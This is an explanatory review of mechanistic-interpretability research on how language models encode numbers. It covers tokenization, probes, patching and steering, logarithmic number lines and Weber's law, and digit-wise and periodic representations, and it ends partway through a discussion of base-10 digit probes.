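# How Language Models Internally Represent Magnitudes and Quantities

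## Numerals, numbers and hidden states

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece comes next. It receives the number 570 as characters, like any word, and nothing in those characters indicates that 570 is slightly less than 580 and far more than 6. To make each prediction, however, the model computes long lists of intermediate values, and researchers can recover from those values roughly how large a number in the text is. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside language models, studies what form this information takes and whether the model's answers depend on it.

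This research requires a model whose internals outsiders can inspect. Companies keep those of their leading products private, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). These models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and a mechanism found in one of them may not exist in the leading models.

### Numeral, number, magnitude

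A numeral is a written form of a number. "570", "5.7 × 10^2" and "five hundred and seventy" are three numerals for the same number. A magnitude is how large a quantity is, whatever numeral or unit expresses it. For example, 570 metres and 0.57 kilometres are the same length, although 570 and 0.57 are different numbers.

A program can handle numerals well without being good at judging magnitudes. It can rank "570" and "580" by lining up their digits and comparing them from the left. The same method would wrongly rank "9.1 × 10^1" (91) above "580", because 9 is greater than 5. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested language models on pairs that mix notations, such as 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. The models made no errors when both numerals used the same notation, but made mistakes when the notations differed. Even GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model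 from 2025, got about 6% of the mixed pairs wrong.

### One prompt through a model

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) traced prompts such as "57 + 24 =" through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J solved about 80% of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J's vocabulary has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 361, so the prompt becomes four tokens: 57, +, 24 and =. For each token the model looks up a list of several thousand numbers, the token's initial hidden state. GPT-J then revises all four hidden states in 28 successive layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's hidden state to another's, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which transforms the hidden state of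 a single token. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a is the contribution of the attention heads, and m is the contribution of the MLP block. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so information that enters early can still be there many layers later, whether or not anything depends on it.

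At the start, the hidden state of "=" contains no information about 57 or 24. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings information about both numbers there. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine that information into a representation of the sum, and later MLP blocks convert it into a next-token score for every token in the vocabulary. If the computation succeeds, "81" gets the highest score.

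A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state of "57" cannot depend on the 24 that follows, and when a long number spans several tokens, the hidden state of its first token cannot reflect how many digits are still to come. Researchers who want a number's value therefore usually look at the hidden state of its last token.

### How tokenizers split numbers

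GPT-J's treatment of small numbers is one scheme among several. Many older tokenizers used byte pair encoding, which gives a token to whatever strings of characters are frequent in a body of text. The results for numbers were haphazard. As Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate, such a vocabulary may include 710 as a token and leave out 711. Developers have since moved towards regular rules, and two of them cover most of the models in this literature. *Benford's Curse* (2025) sorts six open models by rule:

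| Rule | 2718281 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three digits together | 271 · 828 · 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B |
| Every digit separate | 2 · 7 · 1 · 8 · 2 · 8 · 1 | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B |

Newer models mostly split numbers the same way as earlier models in their family. Qwen3 still splits them into single digits and Olmo 3 mainly into groups of three, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026). OpenAI's open models also have a token for every string of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). There is less evidence for closed models. Gemini 2.0 uses the same digit-splitting tokenizer as Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, inferred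 from token counts in September 2026 that Claude models group digits in threes.

When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, a token's place value depends on the length of the whole number, as *IGC* (2025) describes for Llama 3.1 8B. In 2718281, the token "271" stands for 271 ten-thousands. With one more digit at the end of the number, the same token stands for 271 hundred-thousands.

Singh and Strouse measured how much accuracy the GPT models of March 2023 lost by grouping digits from the left when adding seven- to nine-digit numbers. Commas force the groups to line up from the right, so that 8302080 is split into 8, 302 and 080 instead of 830, 208 and 0. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators in the same places worked about as well, while extra spaces elsewhere in the prompt did not help. This suggests that the improvement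 came from the grouping rather than from familiar-looking commas or a longer prompt. Those models are long out of date, and the gap was already smaller in GPT-4.

How a tokenizer splits numbers also affects what a model learns internally. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared models that learned six-digit addition with two different tokenizers. Models with three-digit tokens developed a periodic representation, which encodes a number by its positions on repeating cycles. Models whose tokenizer kept most six-digit numbers as single tokens did not.

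### Probes and their error measures

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact from hidden states, while the language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum:

y = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by the corresponding weight in w, adds up the products and then adds the constant b. Training finds the w and b that give the best predictions on known examples.

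In a regression probe, y is a quantity. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained such probes on Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, using addition questions about numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained the probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number because the largest numbers would otherwise dominate the fit. For 570, the correct output is about 9.15. An output of 9.19 corresponds to 584, an error of 2.5%.

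A classification probe answers a yes-or-no question. It computes the same weighted sum, but y is a score that another function converts into a probability. Yuchi and colleagues trained one to predict which of the two numbers in a prompt was larger.

Three error measures recur. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. Median relative error is the percentage error that half of the predictions stay below. In Mistral 7B, Yuchi and colleagues reached 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19.06% on scientific papers. For the number 570, those errors are about 13 and 109. AUC measures how well scores separate two groups, such as wrong and correct sums. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong sum scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, and 0.5 is no better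 than guessing.

A probe can have a very high R² and still decode numbers imprecisely. If numbers are spread evenly across lengths of 2 to 10 digits and a probe misses every base-2 logarithm by 0.1, R² is still about 0.9999, yet each decoded number is off by roughly 7%. The probes trained by Zhu and colleagues had very high R², but at every layer fewer than half of the decoded values fell within 1% of the true number.

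Hidden states have so many entries that a probe can also fit a small set of examples perfectly whatever the states contain. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted probes with 4,096 weights each to 26 magnitudes and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer, so the scores could not help in choosing between layers. Researchers therefore insist on testing probes with unseen examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another safeguard, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and check how well a probe can learn them. If the probe does nearly as well as on the real labels, it has probably memorised the words.

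Probing results for numbers can mislead when each digit is a separate token. Longer numerals then take up more tokens, so a probe that detects only a numeral's length can still roughly predict the number's size.

### Looking for structure, and interfering with it

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds, without labels, the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark applied it to GPT-J's hidden states for whole numbers and found that position along the first direction increased almost linearly with the number from 0 to 99, with a sharp break at 100. PCA can reveal a pattern like this but can't show whether the model depends on it.

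That requires intervening in the model. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and replace part of a hidden state in one run with the matching part from the other. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the sum 5678 + 1234, and it correctly answered 6912. They then replaced the hidden state at the token "5" only with the one from a run in which the first number was 9999. The answer became 10912, which is 9678 + 1234.

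Ablation removes information instead of swapping it. Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's representation of a number as a helix, which combines one straight direction with several cycles. Deleting only the helix dimensions from a number's hidden state impaired addition about as much as deleting the whole hidden state.

Steering means pushing a hidden state in a chosen direction to change the output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers strongly amplified a direction linked to the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, which then described itself as the bridge. Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B along the weights of their own probe, towards larger numbers. With the best choice of layers, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the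 result shows that steering can influence the answer but not that it can control it precisely.

### Decoded, used, stated

These methods support three different claims. A quantity can be decoded if a probe recovers it from hidden states on new examples. The model uses the quantity if changing that part of the hidden state changes the output in the way the quantity predicts. And the model states it if the text it writes gives the quantity, or an answer that follows from it. (Some studies look just behind the text at the output margin, the difference between the scores for two possible answers.)

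A probe can decode a quantity that the model does not use. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, both equal to the number in the prompt, and the model computes its answer from the first entry alone. A probe with weights 0 and 1 reads the second entry and has an R² of 1, but overwriting that entry with zero would not change the model's answer.

Zhu and colleagues could decode the first number of an addition question from the hidden state of every later token in Llama 2 7B, including ordinary words. But when they patched the tokens that were not numbers in Mistral 7B, the answer hardly changed, except at the last token. They concluded that most of these copies are memorised but not used. The decoding and patching results come from different models, though nothing suggests that the models differ much here.

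Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how easily models can pick up information they don't use. They trained sentence models, much smaller and older than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with up to about 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word representations. When these were replaced with random ones, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

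Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split within a single probe, which predicted whether Gemma 2 9B would answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement. They broke the model's hidden states into thousands of components and ablated small groups of them. Ablating components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on group size. Ablating components that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The study tested truth rather than magnitude, but a number probe could also mix components that the model uses with ones it doesn't.

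A probe can also compare numbers more accurately than the model whose hidden states it reads. Yuchi and colleagues report that a probe on Qwen3 8B picked the larger of two numerals in different notations 98.9% of the time, while the model's written answers were right in 70% of cases. They did not intervene on the hidden states while the model was answering, so the model may never use the comparison that the probe recovers, or it may use it and lose it in a later layer.

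## Magnitude as a position on a line

If a probe can recover a number's size from a hidden state, the model may arrange numbers along a line, with small ones at one end and large ones at the other. Psychologists have long proposed such a "mental number line" for people. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) defines one for language models. It reduces each number's hidden state, a list of thousands of entries, to a single coordinate p(n). The model has a number line if p(n) always rises as n rises, or always falls.

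### Order and spacing

This definition requires only order. A model that placed 1, 2 and 3 at positions 0, 1 and 50 would satisfy it. Two stricter versions also fix the distances between numbers:

equal spacing: p(n) = a + b·n

logarithmic spacing: p(n) = a + b·log₂ n

With equal spacing, the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 100 to 101. On a log₂ scale, the first step has length 1 and the second about 0.014, because 2 is double 1 while 101 is only 1% more than 100. A model with logarithmic spacing would therefore represent 1 and 2 much farther apart than 100 and 101.

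### What the addition probes established

The word "linearly" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' study describes the probes. They predicted logarithms, so their success means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries gives an approximate position on a logarithmic scale. The study did not test how the numbers are spaced, although both AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli cite it as evidence for equal spacing.

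In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe predicted similar values for all numbers of the same length, so it was mostly detecting how many digits a numeral had. By layer 10 its predictions followed the true values closely, but they became noisier in late layers. Zhu and colleagues also trained more flexible probes, small neural networks with 256 internal units. These did no better, which suggests that the simplicity of the weighted sum did not limit the precision.

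The patching experiments fit a line less well. Mistral 7B receives one digit per token, and a probe at the "3" in 1234 recovers roughly 123, the value of the number so far. If addition relied on this running value, replacing it should change the answer a lot. But in the 5678 + 1234 example, patching the "7" from the 9999 run raised the answer only from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had become 5698. So the addition depended on the digit at that token, even though a probe could decode a magnitude there.

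Zhu and colleagues' steering experiment pushed answers upwards, but it used a different direction, taken from a probe trained to predict the model's own answer at the last token. Steering worked best in layers 14 to 19. The experiment is evidence that a magnitude direction affects the result of an addition, but it doesn't show that the model adds by moving along a line.

### How a linear probe succeeds on other codes

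A linear probe can succeed even if numbers are not equally spaced, or do not form a line at all. One reason is that a logarithmic scale is almost straight over a short range. Suppose a hidden state contains only log₂ n, and a researcher fits a straight line through its values at 100 and 110. The line gives about 105.1 for 105, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of equal spacing. Over a wide range, a straight line fits poorly. The halfway point between 1 and 1,000 is about 32 on a logarithmic scale and 500.5 on an equally spaced one.

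A hidden state's many entries also give a probe freedom to fit different scales. For example, a model that handles only the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 might give each its own entry, which is 1 for that number and 0 for the others. A probe with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 would then output the number itself, and one with weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 would output its base-2 logarithm. Both would have an R² of 1, even though all four hidden states are equally far apart and the distances between them don't reflect the numbers' order or spacing. Both probes would fail on an unseen number, because it would have its own entry, for which they had learned no weight. If each entry instead responded to a range of neighbouring numbers, both probes could work on unseen numbers too.

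Representations of numbers can also lie on a curve. A linear probe can still recover the quantity if it increases steadily along one direction, just as height tells you how far you have climbed a spiral staircase even though the path keeps turning. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that curves may even be useful to a model. When a quantity follows a curve through several dimensions, different weighted sums of the coordinates can compute different functions of it, including the quantity itself.

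A poor result from a linear probe does not show that precise information is missing. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested four probe designs on models with a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Suitable probes recovered the exact integer from the token's initial hidden state in almost every case, and the paper disputes that models encode numbers linearly. Periodic representations can encode numbers with this precision.

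Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, measured how often a decodable quantity also meets stricter tests. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J sums and products of numbers below 100, and examined the hidden state at the "=" token. The quantity was decodable in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. The stricter tests checked whether the hidden states form a specific shape, whether that shape belongs to the quantity itself rather than to a related one, and whether the model's output depends on it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed every test. Whenever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was built from cycles rather than a plain line. However, the comparison put plain lines at a disadvantage, because each shape had to beat a baseline that could already fit any smooth trend.

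### Spacing without a target

AlQuabeh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which, unlike a probe, is not fitted to the numbers' values. They took numbers near successive powers of ten and prompted each model with a few copying examples such as "a=a, b=b", followed by the number and an equals sign. They analysed the hidden state at the final "=", using only cases in which the model correctly repeated the number.

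To measure spacing, the researchers averaged the positions of the numbers around each power of ten and fitted a growth factor β to the gaps between successive averages. Linear spacing would give β = 10, since the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100. Logarithmic spacing would give β = 1, and a value below 1 means even stronger compression. They measured order with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the positions are in the same order as the numbers.

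For comparison they used partial least squares, a method that looks for the direction most closely related to a target, here the numbers themselves.

| Model | Order, no target | β, no target | β, fitted to the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
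| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

Without a target, spacing was close to logarithmic or more compressed. Fitting to the numbers made it look less compressed in every model, because this method tends to pick directions along which the numbers are spaced as in the target. Mistral's 14.87 is very imprecise (standard deviation 8.28), but even the smaller increases show that the choice of method can hide compression. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception because the numbers were barely ordered by size along its main direction of variation, so its β has little meaning.

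Numeral length may explain part of the result. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same analysis on random letter strings that matched the numbers in length. A single direction accounted for 16% to 24% of the variation among letter strings, compared with 31% to 60% for numbers, so numbers seem to lie closer to a single line. But in Pythia and Mistral the letter strings were also well ordered (0.89) and compressed (β of 0.53 and 0.60), so some of the apparent number line in those two models could reflect string length.

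An older paper, *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024), also found compressed spacing in ALBERT, a family of much smaller models. Under principal component analysis, the integers from 0 to 100 formed a horseshoe in two dimensions, with larger numbers closer together.

### Weber's law and efficient coding

Logarithmic spacing interests psychologists because of Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity, called the Weber fraction. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, a person can just tell 10 from 12 and 100 from 120, but not 100 from 102. A logarithmic line on which every position is equally imprecise follows Weber's law, because 10 and 12 are as far apart on it as 100 and 120.

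People show a related effect with written digits, taking longer to decide which of two numbers is larger when they are close together. Valério, Debray and colleagues (2026), in *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain*, found this distance effect in behaviour and brain scans. They also found a region of the parietal cortex where preferences for different magnitudes form an ordered map.

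In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for counterparts of human number-comparison effects in the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and a mathematical version of Qwen2.5. They used the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and counting order, and treated more similar hidden states as equivalent to slower human responses. Similarity fell with the distance between two numbers and with their ratio in nearly every kind of sentence. A third human effect, that 8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 1 and 2, was less consistent in the mathematical model. It appeared in sentences about "greater than" but not "smaller than", so the spacing of numbers in that model depends partly on what the sentence is about.

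The usual explanation for Weber's law is efficient coding, the idea that a brain with limited capacity does best by devoting more of that capacity to quantities that occur often. Suppose the number n occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, and each number gets a stretch of line proportional to its frequency. The position of n is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n.

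Cacioli checked whether text has the right statistics by counting about 6 million mentions of integers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Frequency fell in proportion to n^−0.77, which Cacioli considers close enough to 1/n. But with this exponent, the sum above would grow roughly like n^0.23, which is clearly compressed but less so than a logarithm. The match between text statistics and spacing is also only a correlation, since Cacioli did not train a model on text with a different distribution of numbers.

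Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation based on how often words appear together in text. For two months, this frequency depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this kind of regularity shapes word-embedding models, where months form a circle and historical years a smooth curve, and they found the predicted shapes in large language models too. The shapes remained even when they removed every sentence containing two months. Such regularities could therefore arrange numbers along an ordered curve even if models had no need to save space.

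### Distances between hidden states

Cacioli's main study tested spacing in three domains: 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. The main models were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. Each value appeared in five sentences, such as one stating that the number is a quantity. Cacioli averaged the five hidden states for each value, then measured the distance between the averages for every pair of values, giving 325 pairs for the 26 numbers.

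Each theory of spacing predicts different distances between numbers. For 1, 10 and 100, equal spacing predicts a distance of 9 between 1 and 10, 90 between 10 and 100, and 99 between 1 and 100. Logarithmic spacing predicts 1, 1 and 2 for the same pairs, in powers of ten. Cacioli compared the measured distances with both sets of predictions. This method needs no probe or choice of direction, so it avoids the problems of fitted projections.

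Logarithmic spacing fit better than equal spacing at all 16 layers in the second half of each model, which the study had chosen in advance, for all three domains and two distance measures. Rank correlations with the logarithmic prediction ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama, they were 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for equal spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fit better in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which Cacioli added later and tested only on numbers, though the fit was weaker. Results for Llama 3 8B before instruction training matched those for the instruction-trained version, so the spacing arises during pretraining.

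Cacioli also fitted distances between powers of the numbers, where an exponent of 1 means equal spacing and an exponent near 0 means logarithmic spacing. The best exponent for numbers was about 0.01. The result for durations was less clear, because in Llama a power fitted better than a pure logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers.

These results are stronger evidence for compression than for a logarithmic scale specifically, because rank correlations cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten as numbers grow. The durations and distances also came in mixed units, and Cacioli found that expressions in the same unit were more alike than expressions of the same magnitude in different units. Since units increase in size from seconds to minutes to hours, clustering by unit could produce part of the apparent line.

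*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) then used the same 26 numbers to test another parallel with biology. When people and animals estimate quantities, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the quantity. In the models, the hidden states for larger numbers varied slightly less from sentence to sentence. Those for frequent numbers varied most, perhaps because these numbers appear in more kinds of text. Cacioli concludes that the models space numbers as biological number systems do but don't show the same pattern of variability.

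This weakens the comparison with Weber's law less than it may seem to. Variation that grows with the quantity produces Weber's law on an equally spaced line, but on a logarithmic line constant variation produces it. The variation was nearly constant once Cacioli removed the differences common to each sentence. Differences between five fixed sentences are also only a rough substitute for noise.

### Accuracy in comparisons

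A model could have logarithmic spacing and still compare quantities badly. Cacioli asked the models to choose the larger of two quantities, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The quantities were usually written so that comparing digits wouldn't help, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight".

| Comparison | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in different forms | 78.5% | 74.8% |
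| Numbers in a short context | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Approximate arithmetic, such as 47% of 89 against 38% of 112 | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| Plain digits | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% |

For numbers in different forms, Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89.2% when it was three times as great. Cacioli estimated Llama's Weber fraction at 0.20, inside the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen scored 83.9%, with a Weber fraction of 0.18 and a wider interval. Mistral's spacing of numbers was similar, but its behaviour was rather different. Its Weber fraction was 0.53, and the absolute difference between two numbers predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did.

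Mistral's 50% accuracy on plain digits probably reflects how the question was posed rather than a poor representation of number. The model kept choosing the same answer position, and in another experiment in the same study, both models compared plain digits with at least 97% accuracy.

The chance-level results for durations and distances have a similar weakness. To compare "1 year" with "200 days", a model has to convert units as well as compare magnitudes. Cacioli's published plan called for repeating the test in a single unit if hidden states depended on the unit. They did, but the test was not repeated. The results therefore don't show whether the models failed to convert the units or to compare the magnitudes.

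### Changing the position

Cacioli also tested whether comparisons depend on the line. After training a probe on the 26 numbers to find a magnitude direction, Cacioli shifted hidden states along it while the model compared numbers in different forms, and used the same shift along ten random directions as a baseline. At layer 5 of Llama, shifting along the magnitude direction changed the model's choice probabilities 4.1 times as much as shifting along the random directions. At layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that perform the comparison.

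The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Even at layer 5 the shift was only about 2.8 percentage points. In Mistral the two ratios were 2.9 and 2.3, so early and late layers hardly differed. Cacioli tried one magnitude direction per layer, and many other directions would have fitted the 26 data points equally well. Late layers might use magnitude along another direction, or in a way that no single direction captures.

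Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a much stronger effect by searching for the direction that controls the answer. They asked Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for the maximum of two numbers. Numbers followed a curve in the model's hidden states, but one straight direction at layer 13 was enough to control the comparison. In one example, the model was given 12 and 61. When the researchers replaced only the position of 12 along this direction with that of 99, the model answered 12. The swap had the intended effect in 94% of 400 test cases for two-digit numbers, and in 80% to 86% for three-digit numbers. A logarithmic curve described how position along the direction changed with the number.

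They could also trace what happens to the position afterwards:

1. An attention head in layer 14 copies it from the first number's token to the second number's token. There it arrives along a new direction, almost at right angles to the one that holds the second number's magnitude.
2. Neurons (the individual units of an MLP block) in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and some of them compare the numbers within such a range.
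3. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into a single signal for which number is larger.

Freezing just 12 of these neurons greatly weakened the effect of changing the positions. This is the best evidence so far that a model uses a number line, though it covers one model and one task. The experiments show that changing positions along the direction is enough to change the answer, but they don't show that the model needs the direction, since it may have other ways to reach the answer. Because the two numbers in each pair always had different first digits, the results also don't show whether the line is fine enough to separate 61 from 67.

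### Similar digits, distant numbers

If a model places numbers on a line, it should treat 785 as closer to 791 than to 685. As a string of digits, however, 785 is closer to 685, which differs from it in one digit, than to 791, which differs in two. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of closeness affects models' similarity judgments. They asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999.

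They compared the ratings with distance on a logarithmic scale and with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. When they replaced logarithmic distance with the plain difference between the numbers, the combined figure fell to 57%, which supports the idea that the spacing is compressed.

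Context changed the balance between the two influences but removed neither. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers inside int(), programming notation for an integer, the share for edit distance alone fell to 16%, and when they wrote them inside str(), the notation for text, it rose to 31%.

The mixture also appeared in hidden states. Marjieh and colleagues trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers and another to predict their edit distance. The first probe's output correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance is unavoidable, because numbers that are close in size often share digits.

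Confusing similar digits with numerical closeness can lead to wrong decisions. In one scenario, the model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar digits in 37% of such cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47%, 19% and 0.4%. These differences suggest that stronger models are better at separating digit similarity from numerical closeness, at least in their answers.

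Cacioli argues that string similarity alone does not explain the logarithmic distances, since logarithmic magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances and the number of digits for only 8% to 15%. But the number of digits is a poor measure of string similarity, because it doesn't capture that 685 and 785 differ in only one digit. The study did not measure edit distance, and its 26 numbers were mostly single digits and round numbers, which include few such pairs. Its evidence for a line is therefore compatible with the mixture that Marjieh and colleagues found.

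### Numbers in ordinary text

Most of these experiments placed numbers in short, uniform prompts, so magnitude was the main thing that varied. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, instead used 5,000 samples of web text, with Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen3 4B. Linear probes could still predict a number's order of magnitude, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on unseen examples. But when Bassi and Tomar averaged the hidden states for each order of magnitude, they needed four or five directions to account for 90% of the variation among the averages, and the averages did not line up in order. They also used a tool to break the Gemma models' hidden states into simpler components, and none of the 20 components that varied most with order of magnitude rose or fell steadily with it.

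In ordinary text, a number may be a price, a year, a page or part of a name, and the hidden state at its token reflects both its role and its size. A magnitude direction can therefore exist without being the main direction of variation. Magnitude is also harder to decode from ordinary text. The probes that Yuchi and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998 on artificial prompts but 0.51 on scientific papers.

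## Numbers as digits and repeating cycles

A rough position on a line is enough to tell that 570 is larger than 91, but not to add two numbers exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers on this line and chose the number nearest to the result. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. GPT-J must therefore have more exact information about numbers than the line contains.

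Much of that information seems to be periodic. The model represents a number by its position on several repeating cycles, much as a clock shows the time with hands that turn at different speeds.

### The number 37 on four cycles

On a cycle of period T, adding 1 to a number turns its position by 360°/T, so after T steps it is back where it started. The number n has the angle

angle = 360° × n / T

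minus any full turns. A hidden state can store this position as two values, the cosine and the sine of the angle. The number 37 has these positions:

| Period | Angle of 37 | What the angle reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 37 is odd |
| 5 | 144° | Dividing 37 by 5 leaves 2 |
| 10 | 252° | The last digit is 7 |
| 100 | 133.2° | The last two digits are 37 |

In principle, the 100-cycle is enough to identify any number below 100. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error changes the answer. On the 10-cycle they are 36° apart. Suppose a noisy reading of the 100-cycle gives 133.2° with an uncertainty of 20° either way, which is about 5.6 in terms of the number. That leaves every number from 32 to 42. If the 10-cycle shows that the last digit is 7, only 37 remains. (A last digit of 2 would leave both 32 and 42. For this to work with every last digit, the noisy reading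 must narrow the choice to ten consecutive numbers.)

The two shortest cycles together also determine the last digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7. But none of the four cycles distinguishes 37 from 137, so for larger numbers the model needs a longer cycle or some other information about size.

### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) first examined the mistakes models make in addition. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model represented numbers as imprecise positions on a line, most of its errors should be near misses instead. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the wrong answers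 had only one wrong digit. GPT-4o made similar mistakes when adding 15 numbers.

Levy and Geva then trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, trained to match the cosine and sine of the digit's angle on a cycle of 10. The researchers used numbers up to 2,000 and held out 200 for testing. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time but Llama does not, so digit tokens can't be the only source of this code.

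The same method did much worse in other bases. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and no other base from 2 to 14 exceeded 16%. Small bases are harder because they need more digits, all of which have to be right. A number near 2,000 has 11 digits in binary. But bases 9 and 11 need no more digits than base 10 for numbers of this size, and they reached only 7% to 12%. Decoding the number from a single circle with 2,000 positions worked less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart on that circle, so this result rules out a precise long cycle but not a rough one.

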